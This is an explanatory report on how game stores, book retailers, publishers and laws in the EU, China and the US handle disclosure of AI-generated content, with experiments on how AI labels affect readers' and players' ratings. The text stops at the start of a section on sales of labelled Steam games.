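Prizes can punish authors for other people's decisions about covers. In November 2025 the Ockham New Zealand Book Awards disqualified Stephanie Johnson's *Obligate Carnivore* and Elizabeth Smither's *Angel Train* because their covers contained AI-generated art, which a bookseller had flagged. Literary Hub's *Two books with AI-generated covers have been disqualified* reports that both authors said they hadn't known. Their publisher, Quentin Wilson, had assumed that the design studio would use AI and didn't tell the authors, The Spinoff reports. Neither author had any contact with the designer,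 so they had no practical way of complying with the prize's recently tightened rules on AI.

### Children's picture books

AI illustrations matter most in children's picture books, where the pictures are much of what a parent pays for. Foley (2026), in *Is AI destroying the art and magic of children's books?*, describes AI "slop" for children as everywhere and some parents as fighting a losing battle against it. Its share of the market is unknown. The large studies of Amazon ran detectors only on text, so they can't count books whose authors wrote the story but generated the pictures with AI. Many picture books are also very short, which makes text detectors less reliable.

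A parent can compare how characters and settings are drawn across the pages of a picture book, which isn't possible with a single cover. If a rabbit's waistcoat gains a button between pages, or a kitchen window moves, that may be a sign of AI, though it isn't proof. The parent needs several pages to compare, and an online preview may show only the first few.

Self-published picture books usually have no art director, so nobody asks for sketches or opens a working file before the book goes on sale. The author may not have checked the art either. Someone who hires a cheap illustrator online for thirty pictures faces the same problem Tor did with one picture, but has less money to fix it.

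## How do game stores and players handle AI content?

Steam, the largest store for PC games, gives buyers more information about AI use than Amazon, which may not tell a parent that a picture book's illustrations are AI-generated. Since January 2024, Valve, which runs Steam, has required developers to disclose their use of generative AI, and it shows much of what they write on the game's store page. But the disclosures depend heavily on developers telling the truth.

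### From rejections to a form

In 2023 Valve rejected some games over AI-generated content. TechPowerUp reported a small developer's complaint that Valve had twice blocked its game over "fairly obviously AI-generated" material, saying the developer lacked the necessary rights. The decision took more than a week, although Valve had approved the developer's earlier games within a day or two. The developer concluded that Valve had no standard approach.

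Valve said it was still working out how to fit AI into its existing reviews, which reflected copyright law and were "not an added layer of our opinion", according to PC Gamer's *Valve updates its Steam policy on AI*.

On 9 January 2024 Valve introduced a disclosure form, which it said would let it release "the vast majority of games" that use AI. Developers had to describe their use of AI and promise that their games contained nothing illegal or infringing. Valve hadn't settled the copyright question and still called AI a "legally murky space", according to The FPS Review.

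The 2024 rules covered code. Valve's *Content Survey*, the company's guide to the form, defined pre-generated AI material as any content "(art/code/sound/etc)" that a developer made with the help of AI tools. In January 2026 the newsletter GameDiscoverCo noticed new wording on the form, which stated that "efficiency gains through the use of these tools is not the focus" because Valve was concerned with content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players".

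News outlets disagreed about how much Steam's AI disclosure rules had changed. VGC's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* described a major revision, while PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* called it a tweak to a form that was otherwise consistent with the 2024 policy. 80 Level's *Steam Has Clarified Its Rules on the Use of AI* said the change might be largely cosmetic, since Valve had probably never enforced disclosure of behind-the-scenes tools.

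Valve's wording suggests a real change for code but little change for art, sound and writing. The old definition named code, but the new list of examples ("artwork, sound, narrative, localization, etc.") doesn't. Valve added to the confusion by leaving the old definition in its public guide until at least March 2026. It has since updated the guide to match the form, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026).

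### What developers must declare now

The form separates material that AI generates in advance from material it generates during play. Developers must declare material generated in advance if it appears in the game, on its store page, in its Steam community items or in its marketing. They also write a description of the material for the store page. Valve checks the material by the same standards as human work.

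A game might use AI during play to generate a shopkeeper's replies to anything the player types. Reviewers can't check those replies beforehand, so developers must explain what safeguards will stop the AI from producing illegal content. If any gets through, players can report it with a button in Steam's overlay, a panel that opens on top of a running game. PCGamesN's *Valve's new Steam AI disclosure cares about what you actually see* quotes the form's warning that Valve will remove a game whose developer fails to provide safeguards. Valve won't release games that generate adult-only sexual content during play, whatever their safeguards.

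Steam's disclosure policy exempts efficiency tools, but it isn't always obvious which tools qualify. GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact* describes a LinkedIn user asking whether a marketing team must declare using a language model to analyse customer reviews. Going by Valve's wording, the team shouldn't have to, because players never see the analysis, but it would have to declare using the same model to write an advertisement.

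### A worked example

Suppose a small studio makes a detective game. It uses an image generator to draft concept art, the pictures that guide a game's look. Its artist then paints every scene from scratch. Software generates all the suspects' voices, and a coding assistant writes most of the code. The table also includes three variations on this plan.

| Material | Must the studio declare it? | Reason |
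|---|---|---|
| AI voices | Yes | Players hear them |
| AI concept art that the artist only looks at | Probably not | It doesn't ship with the game |
| The same concept art in a trailer | Yes | Marketing counts |
| An AI picture touched up for use in the game | Yes | Players see it |
| AI-written code | Probably not | Valve is not focusing on efficiency tools |
| A chatbot that invents suspects' answers during play | Yes, and it must describe the safeguards | AI generates the answers live |

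The answer on concept art relies on 80 Level's reading of the rules, because Valve's published wording doesn't mention concept art. The answer on code is also less certain than most press reports suggest. An assistant that checks a programmer's work is clearly an efficiency tool, but AI-written code ships with the game, and the "etc." leaves Valve's list open. A commenter on GamingOnLinux (2026) wondered whether Valve left code out because it couldn't prove that AI wrote it, because most programmers now use AI, or because players don't see code.

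The studio's label would probably mention only the voices. That is enough for a player who dislikes AI voices, but a player who objects to all generative AI might wrongly assume that the studio made everything else without it.

Some players object to uses that Valve doesn't ask about. Larian, the studio behind *Baldur's Gate 3*, faced a major backlash after discussing its use of AI in the early stages of its next game, *Divinity*. Larian then ruled out using AI even for concept art, according to PCGamesN.

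### How many games carry a label

The latest full count, We Love It's *AI Disclosures* from December 2026, found AI labels on 18,364 of the 155,371 games released on Steam, or 11.8%. Among games released since the form was introduced, the share was 24.5%.

Those totals hide how quickly the share has grown.

| Month of release | New games with an AI label |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1.7% |
| October 2025 | 26.4% |
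| October 2026 | 49.9% |
| November 2026 | about 53% |

The first three figures come from an analysis of more than 63,000 games, posted by a Reddit user and reported in McFerran's *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'* (2026). The last comes from SteamDB, an independent site that tracks the store. It counted 5,253 releases in November 2026, of which 2,790 had a label, according to Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026). The total was a monthly record, and more than Steam released in all of 2016.

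AI-labelled games account for much of this growth. Steam released about 1,490 more games in November than in October. If both sources counted in the same way, roughly 910 of the extra games (about 61%) had an AI label, which is at the low end of the 60–90% range in GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games*.

The rise could also mean that more developers are admitting to AI use, and these figures don't distinguish between the two explanations. Valve narrowed the rule in January 2026, so a broader rule doesn't explain the latest increase.

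Pictures are the most common use of AI. We Love It found AI-generated 2D images in 65.6% of labelled games, marketing material in 28.9%, music in 17.2% and voices in 9.7%, with some games in several groups. Only 2.2% generate material during play, so Valve's strictest rules apply to very few games. Code is mentioned for 13.9%, though some of those developers probably wouldn't have to declare it today.

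Some older figures for AI disclosure on Steam are wrong. Particle.news' *Steam Games Disclosing Generative AI Surge to Nearly 8,000 Titles* reports what seems to be the correct figure, that 7,818 games, about 7% of the entire catalogue, had disclosed AI use. VGC reported that nearly 8,000 games released in the first half of 2025 alone had done so. That would have been most of the half-year's releases, since only 20,282 games came out on Steam in all of 2025.

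### What Valve checks

Before a game goes on sale, Valve's reviewers compare the developer's answers with the game and its store page. In November 2026 Valve told developers that this review includes checking whether they have properly disclosed AI use, according to The Dispute Index.

VGC's *Steam says it’s ‘running behind’ when reviewing pre-release games* (2026) reports that Steam's reviewers were taking up to 12 business days instead of the usual three to five. Valve blamed much of the delay on games that needed a second review, and said some developers had never run their game through Steam before submitting it.

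A reviewer can easily notice a missing AI label on a game full of garbled signs and six-fingered portraits, but a carefully edited picture or a good synthetic voice is much harder to catch. Valve's guide doesn't require developers to send sketches or recordings, and it doesn't mention a specific penalty for failing to declare AI material made in advance. 80 Level has described enforcement of the disclosure rule as lacklustre.

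McFerran thinks games containing AI material almost certainly outnumber those labelled as such, because developers fear a backlash. That is very likely, but nobody has measured the gap. A 2025 survey cited by VGC found that 52% of developers worked at companies that used generative AI. That figure was far higher than the share of games with a label, but a company that uses a chatbot only for emails has nothing to declare.

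Some labels are also vague. We Love It found 1,150 games whose developers disclosed AI use without naming any specific purpose. The hit shooter *Arc Raiders* has AI-generated voice lines. Its Steam page disclosed only that its makers might use AI-based tools to help create content, so players couldn't tell from the notice that this included the voices.

Steam has no filter for AI games, according to McFerran. Players who want to avoid them can use SteamDB's filter or a browser extension that makes the AI labels more prominent, but neither can identify a game whose developer hasn't disclosed using AI.

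### *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*

Awards juries also rely on developers' statements. *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a role-playing game from the French studio Sandfall Interactive, was the most celebrated game of 2025. In December it won Game of the Year and Debut Game at the Indie Game Awards, a small ceremony that doesn't accept games made with generative AI. GamesRadar+ reported that the organisers withdrew both awards within days because the studio had used generative AI.

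Sandfall has admitted to only a small amount of AI use. It told the Spanish newspaper El País that some of its team had briefly tried AI tools in 2022 to make placeholder textures, which are temporary surface images used until the artists finish the real ones. Some were still in the game when it went on sale in April 2025. Sandfall said its testers had missed them, and that it replaced them with the intended textures within five days.

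According to the organisers, Sandfall's representatives had agreed when they submitted the game that no generative AI was used in its development. The studio confirmed on the day of the ceremony that it had used some. The organisers acknowledged that Sandfall had removed the textures and called the game wonderful, but they had to disqualify it under their rules.

What Sandfall told the jury was therefore untrue by its own account. It may not have been a lie, since the person who submitted the game may not have known about a brief experiment three years earlier, or may have thought that a discarded placeholder didn't count. But the only evidence that the experiment was brief is the studio's word, because players can inspect the finished game but not its early versions.

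Steam's rule is narrower than the awards' rule. If Sandfall had replaced every placeholder before release, it would have had nothing to declare under Steam's current wording but would still have broken the awards' rule. A few placeholder textures did ship, so Steam's rule covered them too, at least until Sandfall removed them.

The strategy-game publisher Hooded Horse bans AI art from its games. Tim Bender, who runs the company, told Kotaku that he advises developers not to use AI even for temporary art, partly because placeholders are easy to forget in a large game.

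### An accusation against the next winner

The organisers gave the Game of the Year award to *Blue Prince*, a puzzle game set in a house whose rooms change every day. Soon afterwards, the gaming site The Escapist published an article alleging that this game had used AI too. Its publisher, Raw Fury, denied that the game contained any AI and said that the designer Tonda Ros and his team had spent eight years making it.

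Wizards of the Coast wrongly insisted that people had made its Magic advertisement, so a publisher's denial doesn't prove that no AI was used. But the public evidence against *Blue Prince* is much weaker than the evidence against *Expedition 33*, whose studio confirmed using AI.

### Should stores label AI at all?

Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, is the best-known critic of Steam's AI labels. In November 2025 he argued on X that they are pointless in a game store because developers will use AI in almost every future game. He said such labels make sense for art exhibitions, where authorship matters, and for marketplaces that license digital content, where buyers need to know what rights they are getting.

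By June 2026 his main complaint was that the requirement harmed developers. He called it "really irresponsible of Valve" and the label a "Scarlet Letter of AI" (Koselke, 2026, *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*). In October he compared AI statements to "mandatory political essays".

Sweeney has a commercial interest in the argument, though it could still be right. Epic runs a store that competes with Steam, and it makes Unreal Engine, a set of tools for building games that now includes an AI assistant.

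His first argument is weak because Valve no longer focuses on efficiency tools, and nearly half the games released in November 2026 still had no label. If the label covered every use of AI, a notice on every game would tell buyers nothing. A more specific notice would still be useful, because players may feel differently about translated menus and synthetic actors.

His complaint about lost sales partly supports the other side, since a label can put off only buyers who care about AI. *Arc Raiders* also shows that a labelled game can be a huge success. He is more persuasive about fairness. A studio that admits to one AI-generated poster may lose customers to a studio that hides hundreds, and the honest studio would do better if neither had to disclose. Better checks would also reduce this problem, but Valve would have to find a way to carry them out.

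Supporters of the labels mostly argue that players are entitled to know what they are buying. The Dispute Index quotes the composer Joris de Man, who says gamers have a right to know, and the developer Mike Bithell, who calls the case for less-informed customers "a wild stance". Ayi Sanchez, an artist at Valve, compared removing the labels to removing ingredient lists from food. Steam's rules are a little looser than those for food, where makers have to list everything, because game developers may leave out their coding tools.

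Many people who make games agree with the supporters. PC Gamer reports that 88.4% of industry workers in a GamesIndustry.biz survey wanted Valve to require disclosure of any generative AI use, a stricter rule than the one in place. Almost half disagreed with the January change.

Players are more divided about AI itself. In a 2026 survey reported in GamesRadar+'s *Survey finds only 31% of Steam users have a problem with AI*, 31% of Steam users had a problem with AI in games and 43% were fine with it. In what appears to be the same survey, summarised by Game Industry Library, 56% wanted developers to disclose AI coding help, so some players who don't mind AI apparently still want to know about it. Only 17% trusted developers to be open about AI-generated pictures and sound.

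Other critics think labels don't go far enough because stores shouldn't sell these games. The animation director Samuel Deats, quoted by McFerran, calls generative AI theft from artists and condemns the "platforms who allow it" as well as the developers who use it.

### Other stores and developers' badges

The Dispute Index notes that the Epic Games Store had no comparable label in November 2025. In a GamesRadar+ headline, the head of the store says, "We do not police how developers make their games", and adds that Epic lets players decide. But players can't easily make that choice if nobody tells them which games contain AI content.

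Itch.io, a store popular with hobbyists and small studios, takes an approach closer to Steam's. In November 2024 it began requiring people who sell art, sound and other materials for games to say whether AI had generated them. Its tags distinguish graphics, sound, text and code, including the category that Valve has dropped from its examples. The rule also helps honest developers, who might otherwise buy an AI-generated texture and put it in a game they believe is free of AI.

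By November 2026 itch.io had added an AI filter for shoppers and was removing low-quality AI games, according to McFerran. The store reminded developers that its quality guidelines had included a clause on AI spam for more than two years. The clause lets itch.io act against large numbers of careless uploads without having to prove how someone made a particular picture. It doesn't help against polished games with undisclosed AI art, and the filter, like Steam's labels, depends on what developers declare.

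Some developers advertise the absence of AI instead. Alex Kanaris-Sotiriou, co-founder of the British studio Polygon Treehouse, designed a free "no gen AI" badge for developers' store pages. The badge is a broader claim than the absence of a Steam label, because developers can use AI to write code and, on 80 Level's reading, to make concept art without needing the label. But any developer can download the badge, and nobody inspects the game first, so a studio could display it in good faith with a forgotten AI placeholder still in the game.

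## What must authors declare, and what do book buyers get to see?

Steam shows shoppers much of what developers disclose about their use of AI. Amazon also asks self-publishing authors whether they used AI, but doesn't show buyers the answers. A growing number of publishers ask too, usually in contracts that readers never see. So an author can truthfully disclose using AI without buyers finding out.

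### Amazon's question

Since 6 September 2023, Amazon has required authors who self-publish e-books and paperbacks through Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP) to declare AI-generated content, according to The Bookseller's *Amazon revises KDP guidelines to compel disclosure of AI content*. Amazon introduced the rule after months of discussions with the Authors Guild, which called it a welcome first step.

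Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines* require authors to declare any text, images or translations that an AI tool created, even if they made substantial edits afterwards. Images include the cover and artwork inside the book. Authors don't have to declare using AI to brainstorm, or to "edit, refine, error-check, or otherwise improve" content they created themselves.

Whether an author must declare AI use therefore depends on who produced the first version. Suppose one author writes a clumsy page and has a chatbot improve it, while another has a chatbot draft a page and then improves it by hand. Only the second author has to declare anything, although the first author's page may contain more of the chatbot's wording. The guidelines set no limit on how much a tool may "improve" a page before it counts as AI-generated. A detector might label the first page fully AI, as Pangram did with the human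 paragraph that ChatGPT rewrote in Ishiguro's style, but the first author could still truthfully tell Amazon there was nothing to declare.

Authors have to answer when they publish a new book or republish an edited one, so the rule doesn't cover a book that came out before September 2023 and hasn't changed since. For a translation, the seller must also name the translator in the book's listing, but the guidelines don't specify whom to name when software did the translation.

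Amazon KDP uses machine learning, other automated checks and human reviewers to enforce its guidelines in general. It may ask for more information before a book goes on sale, and it can reject or remove a book. Authors can appeal. The guidelines don't describe any check on authors' answers about AI, or a specific penalty for a false answer.

### Where the answer stops

The guidelines include no promise to notify buyers, and the Authors Guild has said it hopes Amazon will make authors' answers public. Inkfluence AI's *Amazon KDP AI-Generated Content Policy 2026*, a guide from a software vendor, tells authors that shoppers won't see an AI label on the product page. It also says that declaring AI use doesn't measurably hurt sales, as one would expect if buyers can't see the declaration.

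Amazon labels some of the work its own AI tools produce. An audiobook read by its synthetic narrator carries the words "Virtual Voice", and an e-book translated by Kindle Translate carries that tool's name. Amazon could presumably label other AI-generated books too, since it already collects authors' declarations about AI use.

Authors can still disclose AI use in a book's description, as Future Fiction Press does. Amazon forbids descriptions that mislead customers or misrepresent a book, so advertising an AI-generated novel as free of AI would break its rules, but not mentioning AI probably wouldn't.

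Keeping the answers private also makes the market harder to study. None of the self-published novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues checked came with a statement to buyers about whether they contained AI text, but some of the authors may have told Amazon. Only Amazon can compare authors' declarations with detector results and estimate how many authors are lying.

### What publishers ask

Hachette requires authors to submit original work and asks them to disclose any use of AI in the writing. This might not have prevented the trouble over *Shy Girl*, because Mia Ballard says an editor she had hired used AI without her knowledge. If so, she could have given a wrong answer without knowing it.

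Other publishers ask for more. APS Press, the American Philosophical Society's scholarly publisher, will reject a manuscript at any stage of editing if its author failed to disclose any generative AI used in writing it. Publishers in Austria considered an "AI-free" sticker for books but decided it was unworkable and instead adopted a model contract that requires disclosure, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). Some literary agencies also limit AI use in their contracts with authors, as Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's agency did.

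In April 2026, the Authors Guild published model contract clauses that cap the amount of AI-generated text in a manuscript, require authors to disclose any it contains, and bar publishers from requiring authors to write with AI. Authors and publishers can choose among the clauses or add them to an existing contract, but a clause is binding only if both sides agree to it.

The Authors Guild advises writers who are considering AI-generated material to talk to their agent and publisher, who can then change or waive the contract's promise of originality. Writers who wait until the book is finished may be unable to disclose the material without admitting that they broke the contract.

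The Guild tells authors that they "must" disclose an appreciable amount of AI-generated text, characters or plot to the publisher, but only that they "should" disclose it to the reader. It suggests naming the AI as an author, or mentioning it in the front matter, introduction or acknowledgments. Buyers may not see a note in the acknowledgments until after they buy the book. Steven Rosenbaum disclosed his use of AI there in *The Future of Truth*, but a shopper who looked only at the cover and the blurb would have missed it.

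In May 2026 the Authors Guild revised this guidance, adding a section on legal and professional risks and a framework for judging which uses of AI raise the most concern. The table compares Amazon's rule with the Guild's advice and model clauses.

| What the author did | Tell Amazon? | Tell the publisher? | Tell readers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a chatbot correct the grammar | No | No | No |
| Brainstormed with a chatbot | No | No | No |
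| Wrote every sentence, following a detailed AI outline | No | Yes | Yes |
| Had AI draft several chapters and barely changed them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Had AI draft a chapter and rewrote nearly all of it | Yes | Yes, if any AI text remains | Probably not |
| Trained a model on their own novels and used its prose | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Amazon and the Guild differ most over the outline and the rewritten chapter. APS Press might expect authors to declare every case in the table, since its rule covers any use of generative AI in the writing.

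### From trust to detectors

A publisher that asks authors whether they used AI then has to decide whether to believe them. McGrath reported that in October 2026 some Canadian publishers, including Coach House Books, told The Canadian Press they had to rely on trust.

In *Why the AI Detection Scandals Will End*, the publishing journalist Jane Friedman (2026) calls such talk of trust "nonsense" when a publisher works at scale or doesn't yet know the author. She hadn't heard consumer publishers or agents mention using detectors before 2026. She argues that the books now in trouble date from before the industry understood how many authors use AI without disclosing it. Anyone can run a published book through a detector, so she expects the scandals to fade as sensible publishers and agents start checking the score before the public does.

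Penguin Random House, the largest English-language publisher, already uses AI detection openly, according to Friedman's *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (2026). The British publisher whose Pangram result ended Mertens's deals was reportedly Cornerstone, a Penguin Random House division.

That case only partly supports Friedman's prediction. The publisher did check *Wild Horse Country* before the book came out, but the accusation still became public. Routine checks may well prevent embarrassing recalls, but they could also hide false accusations. A publisher can reject a manuscript without giving a reason, so the author may never learn that a detector flagged it.

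In May 2026 the Authors Guild advised publishers that use AI detectors to disclose their methods, track the software's accuracy, and give authors a full and fair chance to defend themselves. It considers cancelling a book solely because of an accusation or a detector's score to be a material breach (a serious violation) of the contract. However, the Guild represents authors, and a court would look at the wording of the particular contract.

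That autumn the Authors Guild followed up with separate guidance on detectors and undisclosed AI use, *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026). The Guild asks authors to be open about their use of AI, and its overview, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the new guidance as covering transparency about publishers' own use of AI and detectors. Authors accused, like Mertens, on the basis of a score that outsiders haven't seen would benefit if publishers followed the guidance.

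Checking a manuscript for AI text also means uploading it to another company's software. The Authors Guild wants editors and agents to get an author's written permission before uploading a manuscript to a consumer chatbot. An editor with doubts could easily turn to one, because the best chatbots now recognise AI text about as well as the detector Pangram does.

### Labels that don't depend on the author

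The music service Deezer runs its own detector on the tracks it receives instead of waiting for musicians to declare AI use. The detector looks for traces that music generators such as Suno and Udio leave in the sound. Since June 2025 Deezer has shown listeners a label on albums that contain fully AI-generated tracks, and it keeps those tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. In April 2026 Deezer reported receiving nearly 75,000 such tracks a day, about 44% of all new uploads. They accounted for only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer judged 85% of those streams to be fraudulent, meaning that bots had played the music to collect royalties.

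In the summer of 2026, the newsletter platform Substack built Pangram, an AI-text detector, into its site. It did so without consulting its writers or giving them a meaningful way to opt out, according to Lynch (2026) in *The detection wars*, an article for the Alliance of Independent Authors. Some writers called it a witch-hunt, and others thought it was overdue. Lynch reports that writers wanted to know what the score measures and why Substack had set no safeguards before letting readers and writers police one another.

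Lynch, who writes about publishing, describes Pangram's score as the percentage likelihood that a post was human-made. The score doesn't measure that, and many readers are likely to misread it the same way.

A bookstore could copy Deezer's method, at least for books written entirely by AI. If Amazon scanned its roughly 300,000 new e-books a month with a detector that wrongly flagged one human book in 10,000, it would mislabel at most about 30 human-written books a month as AI-generated. Each of those authors would have a false accusation on their book's sales page, so Amazon would need to give them a quick way to appeal. Books that a person wrote and AI polished would be a bigger problem, because detectors disagree about them and Amazon's rules don't require their authors to declare anything.

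### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers transparency and applies from 2 August 2026. It puts separate duties on the companies that make generative AI and on the people and businesses that use it professionally, whom the Act calls *deployers*.

The companies must mark what their software produces, including text, in a form that other software can detect, as far as is technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to give generators already on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to comply. The marks could eventually help publishers, but nobody has to show them to a book's buyer, and a thorough rewrite can remove them from text.

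Deployers didn't get the extra time. They must disclose that AI generated or manipulated a *deepfake*, which the Act defines as an image, sound or video that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

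Both duties have large exceptions. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer only has to disclose that it exists, in a way that doesn't interfere with enjoyment of the work. Text needs no disclosure if a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control, and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

### Would an AI-written novel need a label?

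Suppose a German author has a chatbot write a fantasy novel, puts an AI-generated dragon on the cover and sells the book under a human name. The author is probably a deployer, since selling books is hard to describe as a personal, non-professional activity. But a fantasy novel isn't published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so Article 50 doesn't require a label for the text. This is true whether or not anybody edited the novel, because the exemption for edited text only matters for text that would otherwise need a label.

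The dragon on the cover doesn't need a label either, because nobody would mistake it for a real animal. An AI-generated, photorealistic picture of a real politician on a thriller's cover could count as a deepfake, even if the author wrote every word of the book. The lighter duty for artistic works would then apply, and a line on the copyright page might be enough, though the Act doesn't specify where the notice should go. An audiobook read in a clone of a well-known actor's voice would raise the same issue.

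Nonfiction is more likely to need a label, because a book a chatbot wrote about vaccines or an election is probably meant to inform the public on a matter of public interest. A publishing house would normally be exempt if an editor reviewed the text and the house took responsibility for it. A self-publishing author who carefully checked the book could probably qualify too. Someone who uploaded the text without reading it would have to disclose that AI wrote it.

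So the Act applies to careless nonfiction but not to the AI-written romances and fantasies that have caused most of the arguments. That makes sense for a law aimed at misinformation and impersonation.

General consumer law may fill some of the gap. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders from lying about a product's main characteristics, so falsely advertising a novel as human-written would be risky. It also forbids leaving out information that the average consumer needs to make an informed choice. A reader who complained about an unlabelled AI novel would have to persuade a court that authorship is such information. The case would be easier if the seller had invented a biography for the author.

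### China's visible labels

China's rules come closer to what a reader might want. Its *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which took effect on 1 September 2025, cover text, images, sound and video online, with no general exception for fiction. They require labels that people can notice and hidden ones in a file's metadata. In text, the visible label can go at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in between.

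A person who posts AI-generated material on an online platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. The platform also has to check, and the wording it shows readers depends on what it finds:

| What the platform finds | What it tells readers |
|---|---|
| A hidden AI label in the file's metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
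| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

If someone posts a chatbot's novel chapter by chapter on a Chinese fiction site and declares that AI wrote it, readers should therefore see a notice. On Amazon, only the company would see that declaration. Under the rule in the last row, platforms can also act on a detector's result without presenting it as fact, although a "suspected" notice could still seriously harm an honest writer.

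The Measures also have gaps. They govern online services, so they may not cover a printed novel in a bookshop. An AI company can also give a user output without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the company keeps a record of the request for at least six months. The Measures forbid people to remove or forge labels, but if a writer retypes a chapter, the platform will have no metadata to find.

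### The United States

No federal law requires an American publisher or store to tell buyers that AI wrote a book. The Authors Guild is lobbying for a federal law requiring disclosure of AI-generated content. According to its records, it endorsed a bill, the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, in April 2026.

California's AI Transparency Act goes furthest among state laws that affect art, but it doesn't cover text. Under a 2025 amendment, it applies from 2 August 2026 to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and sound their software makes, let users add a visible one, and provide a free tool for checking whether a file came from their system. An illustrator can decline the visible notice, so whoever buys the cover may not see one. An art director with the original file could still check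 it for the hidden disclosure.

From January 2027, California will also require large social networks, file-sharing sites, messaging platforms and search engines to show users the provenance data they find in files. The list doesn't include online bookstores, so a reader might be able to check a cover's origin on social media but not on the page where the book is sold.

New York has a narrower law, in force since June 2026, on advertisements that feature *synthetic performers*, AI-generated figures that look like human actors but don't depict any real person. Advertisers must disclose them conspicuously or pay $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. Advertisements for films, games and similar audiovisual works are exempt if they use the performer in the same way as the work itself. The exemption doesn't cover books, so a publisher might have to label an AI-generated actress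 in a novel's video trailer even though it could sell the novel without a label.

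## Does a label change what people like and buy?

Creators who keep quiet about using AI usually expect to lose readers or players if they disclose it. Experiments partly support this expectation, because people tend to like and trust a work less when they learn that AI made it. This fall in liking, trust or price is the *disclosure penalty*. Its effect on sales is harder to establish, because AI labels don't appear on games at random, and Amazon doesn't show buyers which authors have declared AI use.

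### The same picture under a different label

Researchers test for the penalty by changing only what they tell people about who made a work. Ragot, Martin and Cojean asked 565 people to rate paintings, some by human artists and some by AI. They told one group that AI had made the paintings and the other that a human artist had. People rated the paintings higher for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they thought the painter was human.

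An AI label can lower ratings only slightly. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 119 people each rated 28 images, half of which were randomly given an AI label. The label lowered the average rating by 0.18 points, though this conventionally counts as a moderate effect once the variation in people's answers is taken into account (*d* = 0.51). The biggest drop, 0.45 points, was in how expensive an image seemed.

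The penalty also depends on what people are judging. *Humans versus AI* found a larger penalty for a painting's profundity and worth, and one close to zero for surface-level judgments. Research covered in PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep* found a moderate effect on judgments of meaning and skill but a small one on beauty and liking. Some people may not apply a penalty. In one experiment described in PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*, the AI label reduced awe only among people who believe creativity is uniquely human.

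### Stories and poems

In the largest recent series of studies on creative writing, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Most participants read a poem or short piece of prose by ChatGPT. The researchers told some of them that AI had written it and others that a person had, then asked them to rate qualities such as creativity, enjoyment or general appeal. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, which would take a story from 5 out of 7 to about 4.7.

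The researchers tried to shrink the penalty by changing the narrator's perspective, describing the AI in human terms, and having people read about AI's emotional abilities, but none of these worked reliably. Stories about aliens drew a smaller penalty in one experiment, but a follow-up didn't reproduce this. The penalty didn't always appear. In one experiment, the label reduced enjoyment but had no clear effect on ratings for creativity or quality.

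The penalty also appeared when 1,572 people read prizewinning short stories by human authors, so poor AI writing can't explain it. Ratings fell by almost exactly the same amount whether the researchers said that AI had written the story or that a person had written it using AI.

*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) found that disclosing AI help lowered readers' quality ratings for essays and stories, especially if the AI had generated new content. The two results may differ because of the wording, since readers told only that someone used AI may assume it wrote most of the text.

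Readers may also rate an unlabelled work lower if they suspect AI made it. Chen and colleagues reanalysed Porter and Machery's poetry experiment and found that readers gave higher ratings to poems they believed were written by humans than to those they believed were written by AI. The gap was about as large as the effect of telling readers who wrote the poems. But some readers may have suspected AI because they already disliked the poem.

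### Trust in the person who discloses

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on trust in people and companies that use AI, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after the designers disclosed using AI. Investors' trust in firms fell by 18% when advertisements disclosed AI use, and students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading.

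*The transparency dilemma* reports that disclosing AI use lowered trust even when people were told that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed what it produced. Trust fell less, but still fell, among people who view technology favourably and consider AI accurate. Disclosure lowered trust whether it was voluntary or compulsory.

Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use. So honesty has a cost, but getting caught costs more.

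### What people say and what they do

People may still buy work that they rate low. In one experiment, Raj and colleagues asked 864 people whether they would give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece by the same kind of author, and the AI label made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence that labels don't affect purchases, because ten cents is very little money and the basic AI label didn't clearly lower appeal ratings in that experiment either.

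*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment on news articles that recorded whether readers subscribed. A detailed notice about AI use lowered subscriptions and the trust that readers reported, while a one-line notice lowered neither. About two-thirds of participants still said they preferred the detailed notice. They may want the details so that they can avoid AI-written news.

For the same reason, surveys are a poor guide to sales. In a 2026 survey, 31% of Steam users said they had a problem with AI in games, but they may still buy a game that uses it if it looks good enough.

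### How labelled games do on Steam

Steam offers better evidence about purchases because its AI labels are public. It doesn't publish sales for each game, so analysts use the number of reviews as a rough substitute.

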